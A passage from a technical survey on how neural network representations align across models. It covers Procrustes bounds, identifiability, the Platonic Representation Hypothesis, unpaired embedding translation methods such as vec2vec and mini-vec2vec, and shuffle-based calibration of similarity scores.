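1. R_X has the same Frobenius norm as X, and R_Y the same as Y. The trace of R_XR_Y cannot exceed the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, which the Procrustes solution attains, so the Procrustes residual is no larger.
2. The second step is a known result about square roots of matrices, the Powers–Størmer inequality.
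3. XXᵀ and YYᵀ each have rank at most d, so their difference has at most 2d non-zero singular values. The sum of 2d numbers is at most √(2d) times the square root of the sum of their squares.

Dividing by the number of items gives the bound √(2d) · δ, where δ again measures the typical difference between inner products. Unlike earlier bounds, this one does not grow with the number of items or require X to have full rank. A search engine that mixes vectors from two models computes the inner product between a rotated vector from one model and a vector from the other. For vectors of length 1, Maystre and colleagues derive the same bound on the average squared error in this inner product.

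If the receiver's later layers never enlarge the distance between two activations by more than a factor K, the bound implies that replacing the receiver's activations with the rotated ones changes its output by an average squared distance of at most K²√(2d) · δ. If K is large, as it may be in a deep network, a small mismatch can still ruin the output. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) gives a related guarantee that uses kernel alignment, the score behind CKA, to bound the error of a stitched model on new data.

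These results take similar inner products as given. *Identifiability* theory asks how far training determines a representation in the first place. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, build on a 2021 result by Geoffrey Roeder and co-workers about models that compute the probability of an output y from the inner product of an input vector η(x) and an output vector t(y). Classifiers and language models that predict the next token do this in their last layer. If two such models assign the same probabilities, then for any outputs y and y₀

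η(x) · (t(y) − t(y₀)) = η′(x) · (t′(y) − t′(y₀))

where the primes mark the second model. If there are d outputs whose difference vectors t(y) − t(y₀) are linearly independent, one can solve these equations for η(x), which is then a fixed linear function of η′(x). This guarantees a linear map between the two last hidden layers, but not a rotation. The freedom is the same as in skip-gram.

Nelson and colleagues proved a result for earlier layers that does lead to rotations. Suppose the layers after a given point stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, and the whole network computes the same outputs in every training run. Any two runs then agree at that layer up to a rotation, a possible reflection and a shift, with an error of at most

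ε = c · √(2L + L²) · Δ

where c and Δ do not depend on the model. The reason is that if the later layers nearly preserve distances, then distances at the hidden layer nearly equal distances at the output, which both runs share. With L = 0 the agreement is exact. The factor √(2L + L²) is 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 0.46 for L = 0.1, so it grows quickly.

They also showed that the remaining rotation can be removed with independent component analysis, which searches for axes along which the data are statistically independent. Applied to each model separately, it can leave only the order and signs of the axes undetermined, so the two models can be compared without anchors.

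The conditions are demanding. L is hard to measure in a real network, though Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that common regularisation methods push networks towards preserving distances. An image classifier that gives every cat the same output shrinks the distances between cats to nearly zero, so its late layers are far from meeting the condition. The guarantee also assumes exactly equal outputs, which is an idealisation, and it does not extend smoothly to nearly equal ones. Nelson and colleagues cite Nielsen and co-workers, who found that two language models can predict the next token almost identically, as measured by the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence, while their last hidden layers still differ by more than a linear map.

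## Matching modern embedding models without paired texts, 2024–2026

If separately trained models arrive at nearly the same geometry, it may be possible to align them without paired examples, as researchers had done with word vectors. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) revived interest in this idea. It argued that neural networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. In the analogy, images and texts are shadows of one world, and larger models recover more of that world.

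### The evidence and an idealised proof

Huh and colleagues measured similarity by *mutual nearest neighbours*. For each input, they listed the k nearest neighbours in each model and computed the share that appeared in both lists. Among 78 image models, those that solved more tasks from a standard collection were more similar to one another. They compared image models with language models using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the image models.

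The highest score was about 0.16 out of 1, so the two models shared only about one neighbour in six. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend continues in newer language models if the captions are clean and informative, but that alignment between images and text remains well below alignment within one modality. The next section covers *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which recalibrates the evidence.

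The theoretical argument concerns an idealised world, a sequence of events that each modality records without losing information. A *contrastive* model learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. At its optimum, the inner product of two vectors is

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities, and c is a constant. If images and sentences both record every event one-to-one, these probabilities are the same for both. The two tables of inner products then differ only by a constant, which centring removes, so a rotation would carry one model onto the other.

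Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, reached the same conclusion for some models trained to predict the vector of one view of an input from another view. The solutions for two modalities agree up to a rotation if the training pairs in both relate the same states of the world.

Real observations do lose information. Huh and colleagues give the example of the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no picture conveys. As a partial test, they shortened detailed image captions and found that language models aligned better with image models when the captions were more detailed. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects on conceptual grounds that a statistical model of reality is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. Alignment without pairs needs only similar geometry,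 whatever the cause, so it doesn't depend on settling this objection.

Huh and colleagues suggested that convergence might make it possible to map between domains without paired data. There was also a practical reason to try, because search systems store documents as vectors, and someone who copies such a database may have neither the texts nor the model that produced the vectors.

### Translation through a shared space

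Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, proposed a stronger hypothesis, that one can learn to translate between the spaces of models with the same objective and modality without any paired texts. Their system, vec2vec, translates vectors from an unknown model into the space of a model the user can run. The user needs to know only the type and language of the hidden texts. Word translation was easier in one respect, because most words in one vocabulary have a counterpart in the other, whereas the two sets of texts here do not overlap.

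An *input adapter*, A₁ or A₂, carries each model's vectors into a shared *latent space*, an intermediate space where the two models should agree. A shared network T processes the result, and an *output adapter*, B₁ or B₂, leads to one of the original spaces. All of these are non-linear networks. A vector u from the first model has the translation

F₁(u) = B₂(T(A₁(u)))

and B₁(T(A₁(u))) should return u itself. The training loss has four parts:

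- *Adversarial losses* train the system to fool four discriminators, two in the original spaces and two in the latent space.
- *Reconstruction* penalises the difference between u and B₁(T(A₁(u))).
- *Cycle consistency* penalises the difference between u and F₂(F₁(u)), its translation into the other space and back.
- *Vector space preservation* is meant to keep the inner products between translated vectors consistent with the target space.

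The last two parts replace the orthogonality constraint of the 2017 adversarial algorithm. A rotation satisfies both automatically, but without them a flexible network could map texts to the wrong points and still produce a cloud of the right shape. The exact form of the last part is unclear, because the printed formula compares inner products from two batches of different texts, which would not preserve the relation between any particular two texts. For one pair of models, removing just this part, just cycle consistency or just the latent discriminators reduced P@1 from 91% to 0%.

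Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million passages per model from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. They tested it on other passages, with 8,192 candidates for each query. One baseline used the vectors without translation. The other used optimal transport to match the two models' vectors of the same texts, which gave it an advantage over vec2vec. For this baseline, they reported the best result from several transport algorithms.

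The table gives six of the 20 translation directions between five text models. GTR is built on a pretrained T5, Granite on RoBERTa, and GTE, E5 and Stella on BERT. The mean rank is the average position of the correct vector among the candidates, so 1 is perfect and about 4,096 is chance.

| Translation | P@1, untranslated | P@1, transport | P@1, vec2vec | Mean rank, vec2vec | Cosine, transport | Cosine, vec2vec |
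|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0 | 0 | 99 | 1.19 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Granite to GTE | 0 | 0 | 95 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| GTR to E5 | 0 | 0 | 84 | 2.88 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| E5 to GTR | 0 | 0 | 82 | 2.56 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GTE to E5 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 5.19 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| GTE to Stella | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Embeddings from the three models built on BERT can be matched to the right text without translation, presumably because the models started from the same weights and kept much of the same coordinate system. The six translation directions among them therefore provide no evidence for the method. In the other 14 directions, both baselines scored 0% and vec2vec scored between 82% and 100%.

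The cosines are much less informative than P@1. For GTR to E5, transport and vec2vec have the same average cosine, although transport finds none of the texts and vec2vec finds 84%. This is probably because all vectors from one model share a large common component, so a prediction near the average has a high cosine with every target.

#### Where the translations fail

The translators also worked on tweets, with P@1 between 53% and 100% among 800 candidates. They did much worse on medical records, where P@1 between models with different underlying networks ranged from 1% to 60%. For GTR to E5, the mean rank was 1,414, although the cosine was still 0.82. Between GTE and E5, translation lowered P@1 from 98% to 54%. Jha and colleagues describe accuracy on both kinds of text as high, which fits the tweets much better than the records.

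Translation was also weak for CLIP, the image–text model. Even with only text as input, P@1 ranged from 0% to 35% for translation into its space and from 0% to 72% out of it. Still, when Granite's caption embeddings were translated into CLIP's space and used to search 5,000 photographs, the correct one ranked in the top 16 in 23% of cases, compared with 75% for CLIP's own caption embeddings and 0.3% by chance.

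Training a translator took one to seven days on a GPU and was unstable. In a test with 15 random starts and a fixed training budget, 14 runs reached a P@1 of 80% for two related models, but only three did for two unrelated ones. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. Without paired texts, a user would need another way to identify a good run, such as the criterion Conneau and colleagues used for word translation.

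### What stored vectors can reveal

Unpaired translation can make stolen vectors useful to an attacker who lacks the embedding model. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) explains that *embedding inversion* methods, which reconstruct text from its vector, assumed access to that model. An attacker can now translate the vectors into the space of a model they can use and apply existing inversion methods there.

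Jha and colleagues tested how much information survives translation by comparing translated vectors with the vectors of topic labels. For tweets, the nearest label was correct 24% to 38% of the time, about as often as with the true vectors. For medical records, a correct disease description was among the ten nearest only 9% to 36% of the time across different underlying networks, compared with 76% to 100% for the true vectors. They also reconstructed text from 50 company emails. For the best pair of models, a language model classified 80% of the reconstructions as leaking some information. That standard is lenient because a correct name or general subject would count, and the reconstructions were often garbled.

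Simple defences include adding noise to the vectors or multiplying them by a secret factor. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* notes that noise soon harms search, and that dividing each vector by its length undoes the multiplication. A secret rotation would leave search results intact, but unpaired alignment can find an unknown rotation. According to *Transform Before You Query* (2025), running the embedding model locally no longer removes the risk. Stored vectors therefore need roughly the same access controls as the texts they came from.

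### A linear map does as well

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, tested whether the non-linear networks and discriminators were necessary. His method uses about 26,000 sentences per model, again without overlap, and fits a nearly orthogonal map:

1. Centre the vectors of each model and scale them to length 1.
2. Group each model's vectors into 20 clusters and compute the cosines between the cluster centres. Then find the pairing of centres that makes the two tables of cosines agree best.
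3. Repeat the second step 30 times with different clusterings. Describe every sentence by its cosines with all 600 centres, in the paired order.
4. Match each sentence of the first model to the average of the 50 sentences in the second model with the most similar descriptions, and fit a Procrustes rotation to these matches.
5. Apply the rotation, match again by nearest neighbours, and refit for 50 to 100 rounds. Each round averages the old map with the new one, so the result is no longer exactly orthogonal.
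6. Cluster once more, now into 500 groups, and adjust the map to the new centres.

The third step uses relative representations, with cluster centres as anchors. Most of the rest resembles earlier work on word vectors, although Dar writes that he developed the method without knowing that literature. Artetxe and colleagues had compared similarity tables, Conneau and colleagues had alternated between matching and Procrustes, and Hoshen and Wolf had used iterative closest point. The main addition is using clusters as landmarks in place of the vocabulary, since two samples of sentences share themes but no items. The method also averages 50 neighbours because there are no exact matches.

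One run took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor. Across the same 20 directions, P@1 was between 96% and 100% and the mean rank never exceeded 1.10. The earlier system was ahead by more than one point in only one direction, Stella to GTR, where it scored 100% against 96%. For E5 to GTR, the linear method reached 96%, against 82% for the earlier system. The linear method's scores hardly varied over three runs per pair. Only GTR and GTE sometimes had a bad run, which still reached about 90%. Using 30 clusters instead of 20 made bad runs rarer.

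Ordinary English text therefore did not require a non-linear method. Dar compared his scores with published ones instead of rerunning vec2vec, but the difference in resources is too large for this to change the conclusion. He did not test medical records or CLIP, where vec2vec struggled, so the result does not show that a linear map is enough there.

The near-perfect scores do not mean that the spaces are nearly isometric. After centring, the average cosine between a mapped vector and its true counterpart was between 0.49 and 0.71. At 0.58, a typical value, the average squared distance between unit vectors is 2 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.84, compared with 2 for unrelated directions. The correct text still comes first because the other 8,191 passages are mostly about something else. A collection with many near-identical documents would be a harder test.

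### Images and words

Matching images to text is harder, because a picture and its caption carry different information. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) began with whole classes, such as cats and ships. For each class, they averaged an image model's vectors over all the pictures and a language model's vectors over several phrases. They then looked for the pairing of image classes and names that made the two models' tables of distances between classes agree best, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had done for words.

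Matching image classes to words without paired examples is a *quadratic assignment problem*, because how well a match for "cat" fits depends on the match chosen for "dog". Ten classes have 3,628,800 possible pairings, few enough to check them all. Most of the 32 image models matched more classes correctly than the 10% expected by chance. The best, DINOv2, reached 80% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on a similar set of sharper images when paired with particular language models.

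Accurate matching depended on finding the exact optimum. With another language model, the exact solution matched all ten CIFAR-10 classes correctly, but two faster approximate solvers averaged only 33.5% and 38.0% accuracy. Schnaus and colleagues wrote a solver that found provably optimal solutions for up to 40 classes. Its running time grows with the fifth power of the number of classes. At 100 classes, a large gap remained between the best solution found and the best one possible.

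The larger tests are also easier than they look because Schnaus and colleagues chose the subsets of classes whose distances agreed best between the two models, which requires knowing the true pairs. Accuracy was high for some selected subsets of fewer than 40 classes and fell as they added more classes.

Their most realistic test used no labels. They grouped the CIFAR-10 pictures into ten clusters and matched these to the ten class names. The best combination of models classified 51.1% of the pictures correctly, well above chance but far below a classifier trained with labels.

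#### From classes to single pictures

*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) returned to Wasserstein Procrustes to align individual pictures and texts. Its method, GeoWarP, finds the starting map by matching clusters.

Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran the widest test so far in *From Pairwise to Collective*. They paired seven image-model configurations with three text models and ran each pair with five random seeds, for 105 cases. They trained on about 41,000 photographs and 41,000 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes, and none of the captions belonged to the photographs. They measured the share of captions ranked above the correct one, which is 0 for a perfect map and 0.5 by chance, and counted a case as failed if this share exceeded 0.05.

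| Method | Average share ranked above the correct caption | Failed cases out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, Conneau and colleagues | 0.431 | 105 |
| Self-learning, Artetxe and colleagues | 0.335 | 105 |
| vec2vec | 0.478 | 105 |
| mini-vec2vec | 0.230 | 102 |
| GeoWarP | 0.146 | 68 |
| Pooled models, Yin and colleagues | 0.010 | 0 |
| Rotation fitted to true pairs | 0.004 | 0 |

The 0.05 threshold is generous because, in a test set of 40,504 captions, it allows about 2,000 wrong captions to rank ahead of the right one. The pooled method's average corresponds to about 400. On a smaller set of 5,000 captions, the pooled method ranked a correct caption first for 22% of the photographs, compared with 36% for the rotation fitted to true pairs.

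Yin and colleagues improved the search by using pairs within each modality. All the image models can process the same photographs, so their rows correspond exactly, and the same is true of the text models with the same texts. They concatenated the image models' vectors, reduced them to 768 dimensions, and did the same for text. Before the reduction, each inner product in the pooled space is the average of the individual models' inner products, so the peculiarities of any one model count for less. One Wasserstein Procrustes fit connects the two pooled spaces with a rotation C. If Q is the Procrustes map from an image model to the image pool and R is the map from a text model to the text pool, then QCRᵀ translates between those two models.

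Pooling raised the linear CKA between image and text spaces from 0.48–0.68 for single pairs to 0.73, but most of the older methods still failed in all 105 cases on the pooled vectors.

### Conditions for success, compared with word vectors

The comparison with pooled maps also shows two reasons for failure. GeoWarP searches for the map with the highest total similarity between matched items. In 48 of the failures that Yin and colleagues examined, the single-pair map was poor but better than chance. The pooled map, adapted to the same pair of models, had a higher total similarity in 44 of them, so the search had missed a better solution. In 17 other failures, the single-pair map was close to chance. The wrong map had the higher total similarity in 15 of these, so further searching would not have helped.

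Hartmann and colleagues had already seen the first kind of failure with word vectors, when the adversarial method missed good rotations between English spaces. Because of the second kind, a high score on the objective does not guarantee that a map is correct. Yin and colleagues instead checked whether maps between other pairs of models produced the same matches. This check separated failed from successful maps better than the objective did, but on another collection, a cut-off chosen on COCO wrongly flagged 13 of 20 successful maps as failures.

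These methods also need enough vectors, and the minimum depends on the method and the models. For GTE to GTR, vec2vec scored 1% with 10,000 GTE vectors, 81% with 50,000 and 92% with a million, always with a million GTR vectors. The linear method reached 98% on that pair with about 26,000 vectors from each model. For images and text, fitting the pooled method from scratch failed on two smaller collections, but training on these two and a third together succeeded. Reusing the rotation C from COCO and refitting only the maps into the pools, which requires no image–text pairs, also succeeded.

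The content of the two samples must also match, as Søgaard and colleagues found for word vectors. Yin and colleagues matched English and Chinese sentences from TED talks, using separate halves of 30,000 sentences and five models per language. The pooled map ranked the correct Chinese sentence first for 89.5% of the English sentences, compared with 92.9% for a map fitted to true pairs.

The same method performed at chance when matching radiology images to their captions and molecules to their descriptions. A rotation fitted to true pairs did much better, ranking an average of 15% of the texts above the correct one for radiology and 5.6% for molecules. The spaces therefore shared some structure that a rotation could use, but the maps that performed at chance scored higher on the unpaired objective than the maps fitted to true pairs.

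## How an alignment can fit unrelated data, and the controls for it

A fit to true pairs can mislead as well, because in a high-dimensional space some rotation fits even unrelated pairs. Chance also raises scores such as CKA and the Procrustes similarity, by an amount that depends on the number of items and the width of the layers. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the score for unrelated data as a baseline.

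### Why a rotation fits random vectors

Suppose two unrelated models each assign independent random unit vectors in d dimensions to the same n items. The inner product of two random unit vectors has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, which is 0.036 for d = 768, so most pairs of vectors are within a few degrees of perpendicular. In both models, the table of inner products has ones on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere. The two tables are therefore nearly equal, and if they were exactly equal, a rotation would map one model's vectors exactly onto the other's.

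To see how good the fit is, write XXᵀ = I + E and YYᵀ = I + F, where E and F hold the small random inner products. The symmetric square roots of these tables are close to I + E/2 and I + F/2. As in the proof of the bound by Maystre and colleagues, the Procrustes residual is no larger than the squared difference between the two roots, and for small E and F the two are nearly equal. E − F has about n² random entries with variance 2/d, so

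‖XQ − Y‖² ≈ ¼ · n² · 2/d = n²/(2d)

The average squared distance per item is n/(2d). For unit vectors it also equals 2 − 2 cos, which gives

mean cosine ≈ 1 − n/(4d)

Random-matrix theory extends this formula up to n = d when both numbers are large. With many more items than dimensions, XᵀY behaves like a d × d matrix whose entries are independent noise with variance n/d². The singular values of such a matrix add up to about 0.85√(nd), and dividing by n gives a mean cosine of about 0.85√(d/n).

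The table shows these results for d = 768, along with the matching results for least squares and linear CKA. All the values are calculated for unrelated random vectors, not measured.

| Items | Rotation, fitted pairs | Least squares, fitted pairs | Either map, new pairs | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 768 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1,536 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.33 |
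| 7,680 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 76,800 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |

Someone who saw only the fitted pairs would get a very different impression of the first four columns of numbers. On a new pair, the fitted map does no better than an arbitrary one, so the cosine averages zero and varies by about 0.036 from pair to pair.

Retrieval on the fitted pairs is even more misleading than the cosine. With 7,680 unrelated pairs, a fitted pair has a typical cosine of 0.27, while the closest of the 7,679 other candidates reaches about 0.14. Retrieval would therefore return the assigned partner for nearly every fitted item, even though the two are unrelated.

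These formulas give chance values for two earlier cases. Sarkar fitted a rotation to 500 pairs of images and captions in 384 dimensions, where unrelated random vectors would reach a mean cosine of 0.68 on the fitted pairs. This supports the suspicion that most of the reported score came from the fitted pairs. Jayatilleke and de Silva used 210 anchors in 300 dimensions, where the chance value is about 0.83. Their better alignment corresponds to a cosine of 0.86 and their worse one to 0.59. Real word vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, which changes the chance value, so the formula can only raise the suspicion of a chance fit, which shuffling the actual pairs would settle.

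### Scores that cannot fail

Measures that ignore every invertible linear map, such as mean CCA, cannot distinguish between any two matrices X and Y that have n rows, p columns and rank n, which requires a width p of at least n. Kornblith and colleagues proved in 2019 that if multiplying X by an invertible matrix never changes a score s(X, Z), then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for all such X and Y and every Z.

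To prove this, we add p − n rows below X to make an invertible square matrix X⁺, and do the same for Y to get Y⁺. The matrix A = (X⁺)⁻¹Y⁺ is invertible, and X⁺A = Y⁺. The first n rows of this equation are XA = Y, so an invertible map turns X into Y exactly. A score that ignores such maps therefore cannot distinguish X from Y, even if X is a layer of a trained network and Y is a table of random numbers.

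Mean CCA then equals 1 for every pair of layers. Centring the columns lowers the rank by one, so a width of n − 1 is enough to cause this. Shuffling the pairs does not help, because every shuffled score is also 1. Avoiding the problem requires more inputs than units, or a step beforehand that drops the weak directions, as SVCCA does, or shrinks them.

### What an uncentred mean adds

Testing on new pairs corrects for overfitting but not for a nonzero mean in each model. Suppose every vector in both models has length 1 and is the sum of its model's mean, with squared length 0.8, and a variation with squared length 0.2 that is unrelated between the models. Over n training pairs, the means contribute 0.8n to a single singular value of XᵀY, so the best rotation aligns the two means. A new, unrelated pair then has a cosine of about 0.8. P@1 stays at chance because the means raise the cosine of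 every candidate equally.

This is probably why vec2vec's translations of medical records from GTR to E5 had a high average cosine similarity even though the correct record usually ranked far down the list. Subtracting each model's mean before the fit removes the effect. The means should come from the fitting items alone, so that no information about the test items enters the map.

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, found the same problem in another form. They compared 44 image and language models, fitting a rotation on some inputs and scoring it on others. As a control, they used networks with random weights. After the fit, they added each model's mean back. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the resulting vectors for input i in the two models. One of their scores, cos(aᵢ − bᵢ, aⱼ − bⱼ), compares the offset between the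 models on two inputs. It was between 0.87 and 0.96 in every condition, including the untrained networks, because every offset includes the same difference between the two models' means.

Another of their scores, cos(aᵢ − aⱼ, bᵢ − bⱼ), compares the direction from one input to another in both models, and the subtraction cancels each model's mean. It was near zero for untrained networks, and averaged 0.45 between image models, 0.73 between language models and 0.31 between image and language models. The plain cosine cos(aᵢ, bᵢ) was lower, at 0.31, 0.36 and 0.19 respectively. Shang and colleagues conclude that models share the directions between items more than the positions of items.

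The gap between these scores probably comes mostly from the restored means. The inner product of the two differences is

aᵢ · bᵢ + aⱼ · bⱼ − aᵢ · bⱼ − aⱼ · bᵢ

With centred vectors, the last two terms average to zero, so the inner product is twice that of a single pair. The squared lengths also double, so the cosine of the differences should be about the same as the plain cosine of centred vectors. Still, the contrast between trained and untrained networks on held-out inputs is good evidence that training produces shared geometry.

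### How fast the chance level falls

Adding items lowers the chance level faster for some scores than for others. For unrelated layers of equal width, linear CKA is about 1/(1 + n/d), which falls roughly as d/n because CKA squares the singular values. The Procrustes similarity falls only as √(d/n). Lowering the chance level to 0.05 takes about 19 items per dimension for CKA and about 290 for the Procrustes similarity. For layers of 768 units, that is roughly 15,000 and 220,000 items.

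*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives a chance level of order d/n for Procrustes too. Its proof concerns the squared Frobenius norm of XᵀY/(n − 1), which is the sum of squares in CKA's numerator. For unrelated data of equal width d, with uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, the expected value of this squared norm is d²/(n − 1). The paper's appendix on Procrustes plots scores from simulations and derives no rate, so the paper supports the order d/n only for CKA.

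The Procrustes score in that paper is also a different quantity, 1 − ‖X − YQ‖/‖Y‖, and a score of zero does not mean chance-level similarity. For unrelated layers of equal size, the score is about 0.29 at n = d and −0.21 at n = 10d, and it approaches 1 − √2 ≈ −0.41 with unlimited data.

Width also inflates a score when the two layers do share something. The paper considers layers whose matching coordinates have a correlation ρ, so the true linear CKA is ρ². It proves that with a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers grow wider. A direct calculation gives the approximate value

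measured CKA ≈ (ρ² + d/n) / (1 + d/n)

With ρ = 0.5, the true value is 0.25, but 1,024 inputs would give 0.63 for layers of 1,024 units and 0.85 for layers of 4,096. Someone who compared small and large models on the same inputs would see similarity rise with layer size even though the true value stayed the same.

The Procrustes distance also comes out too small when there are few inputs. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (Pospisil et al., 2023) proves bounds on how quickly the standard estimate approaches the true distance, which show that the problem is hard in high dimensions. The paper also proposes an estimator based on moments, with an adjustable trade-off between bias and variance. This estimator had much less bias than the standard one in simulations and on neural recordings.

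### Calibration by shuffling

Instead of relying on a formula, one can measure the chance level by scrambling the pairs and repeating the analysis. Dubossarsky and colleagues used shuffled corpora in the same way to test laws of semantic change. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* turns the idea into a general recipe for similarity scores:

1. Compute the score for the true pairing.
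2. Shuffle the rows of Y, leave X as it is, and compute the score again. Repeat this K times. The paper recommends at least 200 shuffles.
3. Sort the true score and the K shuffled scores together, and take the value that marks the top 5% as the threshold τ. With K = 200, this is the 191st of the 201 values, counted from the smallest.
4. Compute a p-value, (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the true one) / (K + 1).
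5. Rescale the score to (score − τ) / (maximum − τ), and set it to zero if it is negative.

The last step leaves a perfect score at 1 and maps scores typical of shuffled data to 0. In the example with ρ = 0.5 and 1,024 units, shuffled pairs have a CKA of about 0.50, so the calibrated score is about (0.625 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.25, the true value. The wider layers also give 0.25.

The recipe does not recover the true value of every score. Suppose Y is a rotated copy of X with enough noise to make the true Procrustes similarity 0.50, and there are ten items per dimension. The measured similarity is roughly 0.54, and the shuffled similarity is roughly 0.27. Rescaling gives 0.37, which is too low. A calibrated Procrustes score shows how far a result is above chance, but it does not estimate the similarity that unlimited data would give.

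The method also assumes that the items are exchangeable, meaning that under the hypothesis of no relation, every pairing is equally likely. Sentences from the same document or frames from the same film break this assumption. For such data, the paper recommends shuffles that preserve the grouping, for example by moving whole blocks.

#### Searching through layers

Researchers often do not know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare all pairs and report the best score. This raises the reported score even if each comparison is fair, because the largest of many random values exceeds their average. Two models with 12 and 32 layers give 384 comparisons. If the random part of each score has a spread of σ, the expected maximum over M comparisons can exceed the average by up to about 3σ√(log M). Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the effective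 number of comparisons but does not remove the problem.

The remedy is to calibrate the reported score, which is the maximum over all layer pairs. Each shuffle reorders the second model's items in the same way for every layer, recomputes the scores for all layer pairs and keeps the maximum. The true maximum is then compared with these shuffled maxima. In simulations with unrelated layers and eight dimensions per item, the raw maximum of linear CKA rose as the number of layers went from 2 to 128. Calibrating each layer pair separately before taking the maximum left some inflation, while calibrating the maximum itself removed it.

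### What remained of the claimed convergence

The paper applied this procedure to the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, which holds that models become more alike as they improve. It used 1,024 image-caption pairs and 204 pairings of an image model with a language model, with up to eight dimensions per item. For each score, the table gives the correlation it found between a language model's ability and its similarity to image models.

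| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RV coefficient | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Shared neighbours, 10 nearest | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, 100 nearest | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Unbiased CKA removes the inflation due to width by leaving out the diagonals of the two tables of inner products. It doesn't correct for the search through layers, which may be why it showed a trend before calibration.

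The correlations are imprecise. The RV coefficient and linear CKA are the same quantity on centred data, but the table gives two different values for them, 0.45 and 0.31. The scores that take more compute, including RV and Procrustes, were calculated for only 48 of the pairings, all with one family of image models. The difference therefore comes only from the choice of models. The trend in the global scores weakened greatly but did not vanish in every case.

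Neighbour overlap hardly changed because its chance level is low. For k neighbours among n items, that level is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 here, regardless of the model's width. A version of CKA restricted to very short distances showed no alignment after calibration. The paper concludes that models increasingly agree on which items are close, but not on how far apart they are, and calls this the *Aristotelian* Representation Hypothesis. Comparisons of video models with language models gave the same pattern.

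All 204 pairings still scored significantly above chance, on both global and local scores. The result therefore limits the claim that better models converge, but not the claim that image and language models share some structure. Rejecting the hypothesis that two models are unrelated also does not show that they are equivalent. Jasa and colleagues test the opposite hypothesis when they compare two random graphs. They assume that both graphs have the same underlying features up to a rotation, and reject this if the Procrustes residual exceeds a critical value, which they estimate by simulating new graphs from the fitted features. For two trained models, both hypotheses could easily be rejected, because the models can be related without being equivalent.

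The surviving agreement also depends on the size of the collection. In a set of 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and in a set of a million they are the closest 0.001%. Two models may both place dogs near dogs and still disagree about which photographs of dogs are most alike. Koepke and co-workers tested the neighbour comparison at a larger scale in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026). According to Shang and colleagues, the agreement fell substantially and was also sensitive to pairings that are not one-to-one. Koepke and co-workers concluded that the models do not converge on a shared model of reality. A calibrated score on a thousand items thus supports a claim about coarse neighbourhoods, and "local" in the Aristotelian hypothesis should be read in that sense.

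### Rotations and freer maps on shuffled pairs

A map's freedom affects both how much it overfits and what a failed fit looks like. Suppose again that Y is a rotated copy of X plus noise, with a true cosine of 0.50 and ten pairs per dimension. Least squares would give a cosine of 0.57 on the fitted pairs and 0.43 on new ones. A rotation would give roughly 0.54 and 0.46, both closer to the true value. The example favours the rotation because the true relation is a rotation. If the second space were a stretched version of the first, a rotation would also miss the stretch, which is a real difference between the spaces.

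In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) compared several classes of map on real networks, using ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1, which predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Each model keeps a vector for every pair of amino acids and refines it over 48 blocks of layers. They whitened these vectors, fitted a rotation between two models at each block, and then reversed the target model's whitening. They measured the fit on test data with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average.

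From the middle blocks onwards, R² was about 0.9 from OpenFold to ESMFold and 0.75 from Boltz-1 to ESMFold. They then shuffled the pairs before fitting and repeated the test with five kinds of map:

| Map | R² on test data after shuffling |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) | about 0.1 to 0.25 |
| CCA | about 0.1 to 0.25 |
| Rotation without whitening | negative, between the rows above and below |
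| Rotation with whitening | about −1 |
| Random rotation | about −1 |

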